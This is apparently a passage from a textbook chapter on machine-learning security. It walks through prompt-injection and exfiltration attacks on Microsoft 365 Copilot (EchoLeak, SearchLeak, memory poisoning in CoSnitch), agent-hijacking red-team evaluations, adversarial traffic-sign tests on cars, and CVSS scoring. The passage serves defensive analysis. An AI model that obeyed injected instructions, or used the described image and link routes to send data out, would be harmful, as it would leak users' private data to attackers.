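It is less clear which step Microsoft blocked. Microsoft said that it had updated its products and that no customers were affected, but it did not specify the change (Goldman, 2025, *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked*). A first attempt at a fix in April had not been enough, and Microsoft found further problems in May. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) mentions that Copilot had begun to strip certain links and embedded images from incoming outside material, which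 suggests that Microsoft blocked the route by which data left. Microsoft had also reportedly introduced options to restrict Copilot's use of external communications, which would let a customer keep the attacker's text from reaching Copilot. The paper draws only on public information, and Reddy and Gujral ran no experiments.

The finders think the fundamental problem lies between the two, where the model handles outside and internal material together. Ravia calls this an "LLM scope violation", in which an e-mail from outside gets the model to act on internal data without the user's consent. Aim sells protection against such attacks, but Reddy and Gujral reach a similar conclusion. They argue that EchoLeak would have failed if Copilot had been designed never to use mail from unknown outsiders to answer questions about internal projects.

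The five questions lead to EchoLeak in hindsight, but someone using them before January 2025 might have missed it. Asking what Copilot's output could trigger, they would have found two safeguards, the removal of outside links and the list of approved sites, and could reasonably have answered "nothing dangerous". Only an attack on the deployed product would have shown that this answer was wrong.

### Fewer failures or less damage

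Microsoft's July 2025 account, which does not name EchoLeak, distinguishes defences that make the model less likely to follow a hidden instruction from those that limit what happens when it does.

To make the failure rarer, Microsoft writes standing instructions for the model and uses a technique called Spotlighting, which changes outside text so that the model can tell it apart from the user's request. An application can put markers around the text, insert a special character between its words or encode it, and tell the model not to follow any instructions in the altered text. A separate classifier, Prompt Shields, checks for known kinds of prompt injection before they can influence the answer. Microsoft calls these defences probabilistic because they only make a successful attack less likely.

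A small chance of failure can matter a great deal when an attacker can keep trying. Suppose that a filter stops 99 per cent of malicious e-mails and that each has an independent chance of getting through. The probability that at least one of 100 gets through is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63.

Real attempts are not independent. A hundred copies of one e-mail may all fail for the same reason, and an attacker who learns from each failure may succeed in far fewer than a hundred attempts.

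Microsoft therefore designs its systems on the assumption that some injections will succeed. It compares this approach to the protections in ordinary software that stop attackers from exploiting memory errors programmers have missed. Customers can restrict which files Copilot may use, and Microsoft blocks known ways of sending data out, a step it took after the researcher Johann Rehberger reported that images could carry data out. It later blocked certain untrusted links as well. Where a risk remains, Microsoft asks for the user's consent. For example, Copilot in Outlook can draft an e-mail, but the user has to approve and send it.

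Microsoft prefers defences it calls deterministic, which guarantee that a particular attack will fail whatever the model does. Such a guarantee can be narrow. In EchoLeak, the browser correctly enforced a deterministic list of approved sites, but data could still get out because one approved service would forward requests to other sites.

Asking for consent protects the user only if she can recognise what she should refuse, and an injected instruction may already have misled her about that. Closing every route out of the summariser would not stop the false warning from reaching her.

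Administrators can also keep the attacker's input from reaching Copilot. Microsoft 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Defender for Office 365 Blocks Prompt Injections* (2026) compares a filter that stops injections before they reach a mailbox with a rule that prevents Copilot from using any external e-mail, including mail that has already arrived. Unlike the filter, the rule does not have to recognise an attack, but it would make Copilot much less useful to a salesperson whose customers write by e-mail.

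### Memorised text

A model can leak memorised training data without any hidden instruction. Suppose a company trains a language model on public web pages, and a hospital trains one of the same design on patients' records. Both models sometimes repeat passages from their training data word for word, and both run in a chat window with no tools or connected files.

Most of the text the company's model repeats comes from pages anyone could have read, so repeating it violates no security policy. The exceptions are passages that should not have been public, which the model can still repeat after the owner has deleted the page.

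The hospital's policy lets staff read a patient's record only if they are treating that patient, but anyone with access to the chat window can question the model. Although the model has no connection to the records system, its parameters may contain parts of the records. The records system can check who is asking before it opens a file, whereas the parameters are the same for every user and contain no permissions.

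An attack on the hospital's model doesn't need an outward channel, because the attacker reads the answer directly. Blocking links and images would have stopped EchoLeak but wouldn't help here. A curious colleague benefits, and a patient who may never have heard of the model is harmed. The hospital could avoid the problem by leaving the records out of training, or by giving access to the model only to staff entitled to read all of the records. The second solution would fail if the hospital later offered the model to other departments.

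Microsoft states in its security documentation for Copilot that it does not train the underlying models on customers' data. Instead, Copilot searches a customer's files when a user asks a question and retrieves only what that user may open. This design avoids the hospital's problem, but it also lets Copilot retrieve an attacker's e-mail along with an internal document, as happened in EchoLeak.

### How the tracing goes wrong

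People who trace a failure can overlook an input, underestimate what the model may read, or dismiss flaws that are harmless on their own. All three mistakes would have hidden the attack in *SearchLeak*, published in June 2026 by the data-security company Varonis, which had found another way to extract data from Microsoft 365 Copilot. Microsoft's *CVE-2026-42824* lists the vulnerability as fully mitigated and requiring no action from users. ThaiCERT's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Vulnerability Could Allow Data Theft Through a Link Click* mentions no reports of active exploitation.

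The victim clicked a link to a genuine Microsoft address. The link contained text that Copilot's search page treated as her own request, so Copilot searched her mail and put what it found into the address of an image. A safeguard in Copilot turned such images into harmless text, but only after the answer was complete, and the browser requested the image while the answer was still appearing. The request went to Bing, an approved site, which then contacted the attacker's server.

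The attacker's request was in the link, which someone listing Copilot's inputs might overlook after naming e-mails, files and whatever the user types. A rule against external e-mail would not have helped, because the attacker could send the link through any messaging service. Marking outside text would probably not have helped either, because Copilot treated the attacker's words as the user's.

People may forget that an assistant's memory is also an input. Varonis' *CoSnitch* (2026) describes an attack on Copilot Personal, the consumer version, that used instructions hidden in a web page. When a user asked for a summary of the page, Copilot stored the instructions in its permanent memory and applied them in later conversations. The attacker supplied the instructions only once, perhaps weeks before they did any harm, and changing the password did not remove them from memory. Microsoft released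 patches in August 2026.

People who consider only the model's task may also underestimate what it can read. Copilot may need only one e-mail to write a summary, but it acts with all the permissions of the user who asked. Microsoft presents this as a limit on the damage, because an attacker can obtain only what the user may open. Varonis objects that the attacker inherits everything the user may open. Both are accurate, but the limit reduces the damage much more when the user is a trainee than when the user is a finance director. In CoSnitch, the permissions extended to other companies' services that the user had connected, and Copilot retrieved a plaintext password from a Gmail inbox.

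According to Varonis, the SearchLeak theft needed all three flaws. Each would have been easy to dismiss on its own. A delay in the safeguard does little harm if nobody can get a malicious image into an answer. Fetching images from addresses that users supply is part of Bing's image search. The link that starts a search seems harmless if only the user sees the results.

The five questions can miss such a combination because they cover one failure at a time, and each "no" may depend on a safeguard elsewhere in the system. It helps to record which safeguard each "no" depends on, and to ask the question again when someone changes or defeats that safeguard. For SearchLeak, the note beside the delayed safeguard would have read "the browser loads images only from approved sites". EchoLeak had shown a year earlier that an approved site could pass data on.

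## Testing whether the attack works on the deployed system

Tracing a failure through a system shows how an attacker might cause harm, but not whether the attack would work. The patterned glasses may fool the lock's classifier on a researcher's computer but fail at the front door. Even if every attack fails in testing, an attacker may succeed with a method the testers never tried.

### Why an attack may fail outside the laboratory

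A researcher in the laboratory usually has a copy of the classifier, but the burglar usually has to design her pattern on a different face classifier and hope that it also fools the one in the lock. Researchers call this a *transfer attack*. The pattern has to work from different angles, in different light, and after the lock's software crops and resizes the picture for the classifier. The lock may also require a match in several frames, check a second sensor, or alert the porter after three failed attempts.

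*Securing AI*, a 2022 CSET policy brief by Lohn and Hoffman, gives the example of a pattern painted on a mobile missile launcher to hide it from an image-recognition system. The pattern has to work in every frame, so one view from a badly shaded angle could reveal the launcher. Lohn and Hoffman thought that demonstrations of attacks on machine learning typically showed only that an attack was not impossible, while those in ordinary computer security showed that it worked in at least some favourable conditions. They still wanted researchers to release their attack code, because models often differ between users and a security team may need the code to find out how vulnerable its own model is.

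For *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World*, Evtimov, Cui and colleagues (2020) had full access to deployed systems with millions of users. They found that even attackers who knew every software component and all the model's parameters seldom succeeded on the first attempt. When the input was video, altered objects fooled the model in only some frames. The researchers suggested that systems should stop responding after several wrong inputs and treat unstable predictions as a possible sign of attack.

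The rest of the system can also make an attack easier. Evtimov and colleagues often found vulnerabilities in the program logic that combined the outputs of several models. If one model failed to stop an invalid input, the next model had to act on data it was never meant to handle, a failure that a laboratory test of either model alone would miss.

An attacker may also have an easier way to get what she wants. Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2025), in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, discuss an attack that alters a medical scan so that a model misdiagnoses cancer. Someone who can secretly change the scan could more easily change the patient's record. Similarly, malware writers can hide their programs from antivirus software with ordinary "packing" tools, which scramble a file's contents, without studying the detector's model.

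Apruzzese and colleagues put this view in the title of a 2023 paper, *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*. The gradients here show which small changes to an input would most affect the model's output. Apruzzese and colleagues could not identify a real attacker who had used gradients, according to *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023). *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) still cites the Apruzzese paper for the lack of concrete evidence that anyone has used gradients to evade intrusion detection.

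But an attack can work without gradients. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) describes how an attacker could make random changes to a file and keep whichever worked best. The slogan is therefore a reason to test crude attacks as well as sophisticated ones. For example, an attacker who can open the lock with a printed photograph of a resident doesn't need to compute a gradient.

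### Altered traffic signs and four commercial cars

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested traffic sign attacks on four commercially available car models from 2023 or 2024. All were from brands among the fifteen best-selling in the United States. To protect the manufacturers, they list five candidate models, including the Tesla Model 3 and the Toyota Camry, without revealing which four they tested. One car recognised only stop signs, two recognised only speed limit signs, and one recognised both. Each car recognised unaltered signs of the types it supported in every run.

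Wang and colleagues chose three published attacks, which they call RP₂, SIB and FTE. Each uses a printed pattern to hide a sign from the recognition system, and each had already transferred from one academic model to another in physical tests. Nobody had published the code, so Wang and colleagues rebuilt the attacks with advice from the original researchers. The cars' software is secret, so they designed the patterns using two public models, YOLO v5 and Faster R-CNN.

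Wang and colleagues tested all 30 combinations of three attacks, two models and five pairings of a car with a sign. They ran each combination three times, driving at 5 mph across the roof of a car park on sunny afternoons. They counted an attack as successful if the car failed to display the sign when the driver needed it.

In 28 of the 30 combinations, the attack failed all three times. In the other two, it worked all three times, hiding the stop sign from the car Wang and colleagues call C2. The overall success rate was 6.67 per cent, whereas the original papers had reported an average of 51.6 per cent for transfer between academic models. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because studies of this kind generally average results over video frames, while Wang and colleagues judged each drive past a sign as a whole. Even so, the published rates were poor predictors of what would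 work on a car. FTE had the highest published rate and had fooled an unnamed commercial car in its original study, but it failed on all four cars here. RP₂ had the lowest published rate, yet one of its two patterns fooled C2 every time.

Wang and colleagues suspected that the cars were storing detected signs in memory. To check, they parked each car, showed it a sign for one to three seconds, took the sign away and waited for up to a minute. When they then drove past the spot, three of the four cars still behaved as if the sign were there. Ordinary object tracking discards an object that is no longer visible within about three seconds, but these cars kept the sign in memory until they had passed its location. Wang and colleagues call this design "spatial memorization".

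A car with this memory needs only one good view of a sign. To hide the sign, an attacker must therefore fool the car throughout its approach, but to make it see a sign that doesn't exist, she needs to succeed only once. Suppose that the approach consists of *m* stretches of road, each long enough for the car to register a sign. Write *hⱼ* for the probability that an attack hides a real sign in stretch *j*, and *aⱼ* for the probability that an attack makes a false sign appear there. Then

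P(real sign stays hidden) = h₁ × h₂ × … × hₘ

P(false sign appears) = 1 − (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂) … (1 − aₘ).

If each attack has a 50 per cent chance of succeeding in each of five stretches of the approach, the real sign stays hidden throughout only 3.1 per cent of the time, while the false sign appears at least once 96.9 per cent of the time. An average over the whole approach would give 50 per cent for both attacks.

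Wang and colleagues used a version of these formulas to reassess the attacks on stop signs. The table's last two columns give their results for academic models that the attacker had full access to.

| Attack | Published transfer rate | Combinations that worked on cars | Average over distances | Hidden for the whole approach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RP₂ | 18.9% | 1 of 10 | 56.8% | 6.6% |
| SIB | 46.1% | 1 of 10 | 87.1% | 45.1% |
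| FTE | 89.8% | 0 of 10 | 47.5% | 5.2% |

The memory that protects a car against hidden signs also makes it more vulnerable to false ones. Wang and colleagues calculated that transfer attacks using the SIB method would succeed 12.4 per cent of the time at hiding a stop sign and 64.2 per cent of the time at making one appear. They did not test false signs on the commercial cars.

Memory doesn't explain which cars resisted the attacks. The only car they fooled, C2, had this memory, while C1 lacked it and still recognised the stop sign under all six patterns. Wang and colleagues call the memory design one potential major factor, but they could not inspect the cars' software to look for others. Their formulas also treat the stretches of road as independent, which is doubtful if, for example, glare spoils a printed pattern for the whole approach.

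Three attempts per combination are also very few. An attack that works half of the time would fail three times in a row 12.5 per cent of the time. Wang and colleagues reply that each drive gives the recognition system many chances to see the sign, so they would not expect a few more drives to change the result. They estimate that thirty attempts per combination would have taken at least ten hours, during which the light would have changed.

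The results provide little evidence about other cars. Wang and colleagues estimate that their tests represent at least 33.2 per cent of the sign-recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023. But this figure counts the total sales of all five candidate brands, one of which they did not test, and assumes that a brand's other models behave like the one they drove. The tests also don't show whether the results would hold at night, in rain, at normal speeds or after a software update.

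These results are even weaker evidence about a determined attacker, who could buy one of these cars and adjust her pattern until it worked. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reports that altered speed limit signs consistently fooled one commercial system in real driving conditions.

Although the average is low, C2 missed the same altered stop sign three times out of three. Wang and colleagues reported the problem to the car's manufacturer. However, they measured what the car displayed, and a driver who is looking at the road may still see the sign and stop.

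### When a robust model is worth its cost

If a test shows that an attack works, the owner could replace the classifier with a *robust* one, trained to resist altered inputs. Robust models are usually less accurate on ordinary inputs, so Raff and colleagues ask how much accuracy is worth giving up.

Write *A* for the accuracy of the ordinary model, *z* for the accuracy lost by making it robust, and *p* for the share of inputs that are attacks. An ordinary error costs *cₙ* and a successful attack costs *cₐ*. Raff and colleagues assume that every attack on the ordinary model succeeds. In their equation, attacks on the robust model succeed only as often as it makes ordinary errors. The expected costs per input are then

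ordinary model: cₙ(1 − p)(1 − A) + cₐp

robust model: (1 − A + z)(cₙ(1 − p) + cₐp).

Setting these equal gives the largest loss of accuracy that is worth accepting:

z = cₐpA / (cₙ(1 − p) + cₐp).

If both kinds of error are equally harmful, this reduces to *z* = *pA*. If a model is 95 per cent accurate and attacks make up 1 per cent of inputs, the robust model must be at least 94.05 per cent accurate to be worth using instead.

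Few robust models come that close. Lohn and Hoffman describe a competition to defend image classifiers in which the winning entry's accuracy fell from 79 to 62 per cent. By the formula, that loss is worthwhile only if more than a fifth of all inputs are attacks. Even that threshold is too low, because the winning model still failed against more than half of the altered images.

The result changes greatly when a successful attack does more harm than an ordinary mistake. If it does 100 times as much, robust training could lower the 95 per cent accurate model's accuracy by up to 48 percentage points and still be worthwhile. At the door, an ordinary mistake usually makes a resident look at the camera again, while a successful attack lets in a burglar. Raff and colleagues accept that the harms can differ by orders of magnitude, as when a criminal moves a fraudulent loan abroad. They also note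 that robust training can easily take 100 to 1,000 times as much computation, which these equations leave out.

Another difficulty is that *p* can change. A landlord who sees no attacks this year may see many once someone publishes a pattern that works.

Raff and colleagues think evasion by an attacker with limited access to the model is realistic. They think most companies can disregard poisoning and can protect training data with techniques other than robust training. They consider attacks that need full access generally impractical, because anyone with that much access probably has easier options. They base these ratings on their own judgement of what an average company faces. They then examine eight cases that others had presented as real-world or practical attacks.

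| Case | Remedy that Raff and colleagues suggest |
|---|---|
| Harmless strings added to malware deceive the Cylance antivirus program | A robust model |
| A face-recognition company exposes its training data and code | A robust model, with the original data kept offline |
| Researchers copy a translation model by querying it | None, because copying all its language pairs would take too much work |
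| A printed patch on a hat defeats face recognition | Cropping out the patch, or a varying threshold |
| Someone copies Proofpoint's spam filter and evades it | None, because the rest of the detection system still works |
| Fraudsters use stolen photographs and deepfakes to invoice a Chinese tax office | Fingerprints, or cryptographic keys issued in person |
| Google accuses Microsoft's Bing of copying its search results | None |
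| A sound played during speech defeats voice verification | Accepting only registered devices |

The tax fraud brought in $77 million and required only stolen photographs and deepfakes. Raff and colleagues think face recognition was the wrong choice for that purpose, no matter how robust the model was.

They recommend robust models mainly when a data theft has given attackers inside knowledge, or when a company ships its model to customers, who can take it apart. They also want governments, banks and companies that supply models to others to prioritize robustness. Other companies should plan for it in the long term, since attacking the model will eventually become the easiest option as ordinary security improves.

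None of the eight cases involves an assistant that follows hidden instructions. Much of the argument depends on how hard it is to attack a model from outside, so it is weaker when an attacker only has to send an e-mail.

### Standard tests that understate the danger

In January 2025 the US AI Safety Institute, now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested an agent, a language model that can use tools to carry out tasks. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* describes the tests, which used AgentDojo, a collection of simulated settings from researchers at ETH Zurich. In each scenario, the agent encounters an indirect prompt injection while doing an ordinary task for a user, and the attack succeeds if the agent carries out the injection's harmful task.

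The agent used the October 2024 version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of the models that best resisted AgentDojo's attacks. The strongest existing attack succeeded in 11 per cent of cases. Specialists from CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then wrote new attacks for this model. They developed the attacks on some of the user tasks in a simulated office and tested them on others they had set aside. The strongest new attack succeeded in 81 per cent of cases. The new attacks also worked in the three other simulated settings (travel, banking and Slack), so a real attacker might not need to know much about the agent's environment.

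A company that ran only the standard test would have seen a result of 11 per cent and might have let the agent handle its e-mail. The test mainly measured resistance to known attacks, and the model had improved against those. Wang and colleagues' result may have the same weakness, because the attacks they used were not designed for those cars.

An average over different kinds of harm can also mislead. CAISI looked at five harmful tasks, ranging from sending an innocuous e-mail to stealing a user's largest files, deleting the originals and demanding a ransom. The average success rate was 57 per cent. Hidden instructions to download and run a malicious program often succeeded, and an attacker who can do this can attack the computer in many other ways. Attacks that stole large amounts of data succeeded less often, but CAISI warns against disregarding them because the harm would be much greater.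 A company whose agent cannot run programs should ignore the malicious-program result and look closely at the e-mail result.

### What repeated attempts add

Most such tests count a single attempt per attack, although an attacker can often easily try again. As in the earlier calculation for malicious e-mails, *n* independent attempts that each succeed with probability *q* produce at least one success with probability 1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ. If *q* is 1 per cent, that probability is 9.6 per cent after 10 attempts, 63.4 per cent after 100 and 99.3 per cent after 500. The same formula applies to the false traffic sign, with each stretch of road counting as one attempt.

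CAISI repeated each of its five attacks 25 times, and the average success rate rose from 57 to 80 per cent. If each attempt had had an independent 57 per cent chance of success, the chance of all 25 failing would have been less than one in a billion. So repetition made the attacks considerably more dangerous, but much less so than this calculation predicts.

One likely reason is that the 57 per cent is an average over cases with different success rates. Suppose the patterned glasses always open one lock in 100 and never open the others. The average success rate is 1 per cent, but a burglar who tries the glasses 500 times at one randomly chosen lock still has only a 1 per cent chance of getting in. Repeating an attempt on a language model can give a different result, because the model's answers are partly random, but some combinations of wording and task may almost never succeed.

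As with the e-mails, an attacker who learns from her failures may succeed sooner than the formula predicts. A lockout after a few failures would help the defender, unless the attacker can send each message from a new account.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a larger study, a public competition run by the security company Gray Swan with developers and the American and British institutes. Its 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. To succeed, an attack generally had to make the agent do something harmful and leave no sign of it in the agent's final answer to the user. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

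Dziemian and colleagues call these rates an upper bound on the agents' vulnerability to single-turn attacks. Participants could read the conversation in advance and knew exactly which action they had to cause, whereas a real attacker would have to find out or guess. But the rates also count every draft a participant tried. When the organisers later repeated successful attacks on the same Claude and GPT models, at least half worked again. A rate of 0.5 per cent therefore reflects how much work it takes to find an attack, and it greatly understates the danger from an attack someone has already found.

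Some scenarios in the competition were probably much harder to attack than others. Participants made about 12,000 attempts on Claude Opus 4.5 across 37 scenarios, or roughly 324 per scenario. If each attempt had an independent 0.5 per cent chance of success, they should have succeeded at least once in about 80 per cent of the scenarios, but they did so in only 13, or 35 per cent. The comparison is rough because participants chose where to spend their effort.

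The same model's results also varied with the kind of work it did. Gemini 2.5 Pro failed in 16.2 per cent of attempts when it operated a computer through screenshots, mouse and keyboard, and in 8.9 per cent when it called software tools directly.

Test results also depend on which model the attacks were developed against. Attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL 235B, a weaker model, never worked on Claude Opus 4.5, so a test of Claude Opus 4.5 using only those attacks would have reported no successes. The 44 attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 worked on each of the other models between 44 and 81 per cent of the time. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* recommends such competitions because people can keep adapting their attacks to the target.

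The agents in the competition worked in simulated settings, without the filters and permission checks that a particular product might add. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) mentions that Gray Swan repeated the competition several times up to August 2026. It also describes a three-week bug bounty for attacks on production agent harnesses, the software that real products put around a model. Such attacks are a closer test of whether a deployed product is vulnerable.

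### What a test report should state

A report on the patterned glasses would be of little use to the landlord if it said only that the attack succeeded in 3 per cent of attempts. It should include:

- **The system tested.** This means the lock's model and software version, its settings, and which safeguards were active, including the porter.
- **The attacker's position.** The testers should say what they knew about the lock, whether they could practise on one, and how long they spent. They should also say whether they designed the glasses for this lock or borrowed the pattern from elsewhere.
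- **What counted as success.** A wrong name in the log is less serious than an open door, and an attack that nobody notices is worse than one that sets off an alarm.
- **The results for each condition.** The landlord needs the number of attempts and successes by day and by night, and needs to know whether the testers repeated one pattern or tried a new one each time. The report should name any conditions they left out.
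- **Performance without an attack.** A lock that turns everyone away will also resist the glasses.
- **Easier ways in.** If a printed photograph also opens the door, the landlord should deal with that first.

A report of no successes should also give the largest success rate that the test could have missed. If three independent attempts all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as 63 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. To rule out a rate of 1 per cent at the same level, the testers would need 299 failures in a row, and the result would apply only to the glasses they tried.

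## Scoring the same flaw in different uses

Many security teams start from the CVSS score when deciding which vulnerabilities to deal with first. Everyone who uses an affected product sees the same published score, although a flaw in a classifier may open a locked door for one user and misfile a picture for another.

CVSS belongs to FIRST, an American non-profit that supports computer incident response teams. In version 3.1, the published number is usually the *base score*. It covers the features of a vulnerability that stay the same over time and from user to user, and assumes the "reasonable worst case" across deployments.

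### How the base score works

An analyst chooses a value for each of eight metrics. The values for seven of the metrics stand for numbers in a formula, and the value for the eighth, scope, determines which version of the formula applies.

| Metric | What it records | Values |
|---|---|---|
| Attack vector | How close the attacker has to get | Network 0.85, adjacent 0.62, local 0.55, physical 0.20 |
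| Attack complexity | Whether the attacker can expect repeatable success without special preparation | Low 0.77, high 0.44 |
| Privileges required | What access the attacker needs beforehand | None 0.85, low 0.62, high 0.27 (with changed scope, low is 0.68 and high is 0.50) |
| User interaction | Whether another person has to do something | None 0.85, required 0.62 |
| Scope | Whether the attack affects anything outside the vulnerable component's own security boundary | Unchanged, changed |
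| Confidentiality, integrity and availability | How much of each the victim loses | High 0.56, low 0.22, none 0 |

The first four metrics give the exploitability:

exploitability = 8.22 × vector × complexity × privileges × interaction.

Write *C*, *I* and *A* for the losses of confidentiality, integrity and availability. They combine into a single number, *s*:

s = 1 − (1 − C)(1 − I)(1 − A).

One high loss gives 0.56, two give 0.81 and three give 0.91, so each further loss adds less than the one before. The impact is then

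unchanged scope: 6.42 × s

changed scope: 7.52 × (s − 0.029) − 3.25 × (s − 0.02)¹⁵.

If the impact is zero or less, the base score is 0. Otherwise, the score is the sum of impact and exploitability, multiplied by 1.08 if the scope has changed. It is capped at 10 and rounded up to one decimal place. Scores below 4.0 are low, 4.0 to 6.9 medium, 7.0 to 8.9 high, and 9.0 or above critical.

The specification doesn't explain the 15th power or the constants. FIRST's experts had sorted real vulnerabilities into severity levels by judgement, and mathematicians then looked for an equation that reproduced the sorting. *Measuring the Common Vulnerability Scoring System Base Score Equation* (Mell, Spring and colleagues, 2022) checked the result with 12 of those experts. They compared 66 combinations of metric values, which cover 90 per cent of the entries in the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD).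 The equation's scores differed from the nearest set of scores that fitted the experts' combined judgement by 0.13 points on average and 0.40 at most.

The equation thus summarizes its maintainers' opinions well, but this does not show that the scores match the harm that vulnerabilities do. The experts also judged combinations of values without considering any deployment.

### A score of 10.0 for gradient descent

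Spring and colleagues tried the formula on VU#425163, CERT/CC's note on the flaw in classifiers trained by gradient descent. They could think of plausible cases in which an attacker works over a network, automates the attack, and needs no login or help from a user. The scope changes, because misleading the model can change the behaviour of the car or robot that contains it. They left confidentiality at none and set integrity to high. Availability is also high, because a Tesla could crash if an attacker forces it to change lanes.

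With FIRST's constants, the steps are:

exploitability = 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 ≈ 3.89

s = 1 − (1 − 0)(1 − 0.56)(1 − 0.56) ≈ 0.806

impact = 7.52 × (0.806 − 0.029) − 3.25 × (0.806 − 0.02)¹⁵ ≈ 5.76

1.08 × (5.76 + 3.89) ≈ 10.4, which the limit reduces to 10.0.

Spring and colleagues think this score is probably unreasonable, or at least out of line with the scores of other vulnerabilities. An analyst can usually identify the reasonable worst case for a door lock because locks have a limited range of uses, but an algorithm has so many possible uses that it is hard to say which worst cases are reasonable.

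One of FIRST's rules makes this harder. If an attack works only in a specific configuration, the analyst has to assume that configuration, such as a web server with an optional feature turned on. If the choice of product also counts as configuration, an analyst scoring gradient descent has to assume that the algorithm trained a model that steers a car.

The 10.0 also combines the worst features of different attacks. The remote attacker might be someone sending pictures to an online classifier, where nothing can crash. In the lane-change demonstration, somebody had to put stickers on the road. The nearest attack vector value for that is "Physical", but it fits badly because FIRST reserves it for attackers who touch or manipulate the vulnerable component itself. Changing the vector to "Physical" lowers the score to 7.3. If the analyst also sets attack complexity to high, because the stickers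 take preparation, the score falls to 6.8, which is rated medium.

Spring and colleagues were unsure whether the flaw was exceptionally bad or CVSS was unsuited to it, but they suspected the latter. People who work with industrial control systems, medical devices and robots had already complained about CVSS, and SecurityWeek reported similar complaints from specialists in healthcare and industry when version 3.1 appeared. Version 3.1 has no base metric for injury, so Spring and colleagues had to enter a car crash as a loss of availability, the same value an analyst would give to a website that an attacker had shut down.

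### A score of 3.3 for a photo sorter

Spring and colleagues scored only the algorithm. An invented product with the same flaw provides a comparison. An estate agent uses an offline program to file photographs of houses, and the office allows only its staff to influence the filing. A stranger sends the agent an altered photograph, and when the agent opens it, the program puts it in the wrong folder.

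The attack vector is local, since the program has no network connection and the agent has to open the file. FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System* (2023), the specification of version 4.0, gives tricking someone into opening a malicious document as an example of a local attack. The complexity is low and the stranger needs no privileges, but user interaction is required. Nothing outside the program changes, and the only loss is a low one of integrity:

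exploitability = 8.22 × 0.55 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.62 ≈ 1.835

impact = 6.42 × 0.22 ≈ 1.412

1.835 + 1.412 = 3.247, which rounds up to 3.3.

In the private album described earlier, the same mistake causes none of the three losses. The impact is therefore 0, and so is the base score, however easy the classifier is to mislead.

FIRST describes integrity in CVSS 3.1 as "the trustworthiness and veracity of information", and on a strict reading of "veracity" the album would also score 3.3. CVSS measures the severity of a vulnerability that is already assumed to exist, so someone has to settle the security policy before calculating a score.

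### Adjusting a score to one deployment

CVSS has *environmental metrics*, which let users rescore a flaw for their own deployment by replacing any of the eight base values. If the estate agent started from the published 10.0, she would replace five values (vector, interaction, scope, integrity and availability) and arrive at the same 3.3.

She can also state how much confidentiality, integrity and availability matter to her. Each of these *security requirements* multiplies the corresponding loss by 0.5 if it is low, 1 if it is medium and 1.5 if it is high. With *r* for the requirements, the combined loss becomes

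s = 1 − (1 − r꜀C)(1 − rᵢI)(1 − rₐA),

up to a maximum of 0.915. If misfiled houses would cost the agent sales and she sets the integrity requirement to high, her 3.3 rises to 4.0 and becomes medium. If she hardly cares, it falls to 2.6.

A third group, the *temporal metrics*, covers whether attack code is available, whether a fix exists and how certain the reports are. These can lower a score by at most about a fifth and never raise it.

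The maker of a product, or someone acting for the maker, usually supplies the base score. FIRST leaves the environmental metrics to the organisations that use the product, because they know their own systems best. NVD's *Vulnerability Metrics* states that the database provides only base metrics and offers a calculator for the rest. A score taken from the database alone therefore has no information about the user's own deployment. For this reason, *Measuring the severity of vulnerabilities*, from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, warns that the base score measures severity and should not be the only tool for judging risk.

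### What version 4.0 changed

FIRST released CVSS 4.0 in November 2023, with new labels that show which metrics went into a score: CVSS-B for base metrics alone, CVSS-BE for base and environmental metrics, CVSS-BT for base and threat metrics (which replaced the temporal ones), and CVSS-BTE for all three. According to The Hacker News' *CVSS 4.0 Vulnerability Scoring System* (2023), FIRST wanted to reinforce the idea that CVSS is "not just the Base score". A 10.0 for gradient descent would now be labeled CVSS-B, so readers could see that the score did not yet account for any deployment.

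*Common Vulnerability Scoring System Version 4.0*, a list of the changes, records that FIRST also dropped the scope metric. Analysts now rate losses to the vulnerable system and to any "subsequent" system separately, so for a self-driving car they could rate the wrong label apart from the resulting crash. FIRST counts human safety among the subsequent systems, which partly answers the old complaint. There is also a safety metric, but it belongs to a supplemental group that doesn't affect the score, and FIRST still lists threats to life and property among the factors that CVSS leaves out.

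User interaction now has two degrees. It is passive if the victim only does what she would have done anyway, and active if she has to take a specific, conscious step. EchoLeak seems to be passive, because the employee just asked Copilot an ordinary question. SearchLeak looks active, because the victim clicked a prepared link.

Another new metric, *attack requirements*, records whether an attack's success depends on conditions in the deployment that exist for reasons other than security. FIRST's examples include attacks that may need several attempts because the attacker cannot control the timing. A hidden instruction that a language model follows only some of the time could plausibly count too. But the metric has only two values, none and present, so an injection that works once in 200 attempts would get the same value as one that works half the time. The earlier competition results varied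 by more than a factor of ten between models, and a CVSS score would not reflect most of that variation.

### Decision trees and scores for AI

Spring and colleagues suggest that another scheme, Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC), would be easier to adapt to flaws in algorithms. Spring was also the first author of the SSVC proposal. SSVC replaces the score with a decision tree for each kind of stakeholder. The questions in the tree cover the context, and the stakeholder who has to act answers them.

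This approach suits the face lock because the company that trained the classifier has to decide whether to retrain it, while the landlord has to decide whether to hire a porter. A single number doesn't help either of them much. They also don't have to imagine the worst possible use of gradient descent. But a landlord can learn little from another landlord's decision unless their buildings are alike, whereas anyone can look up a base score.

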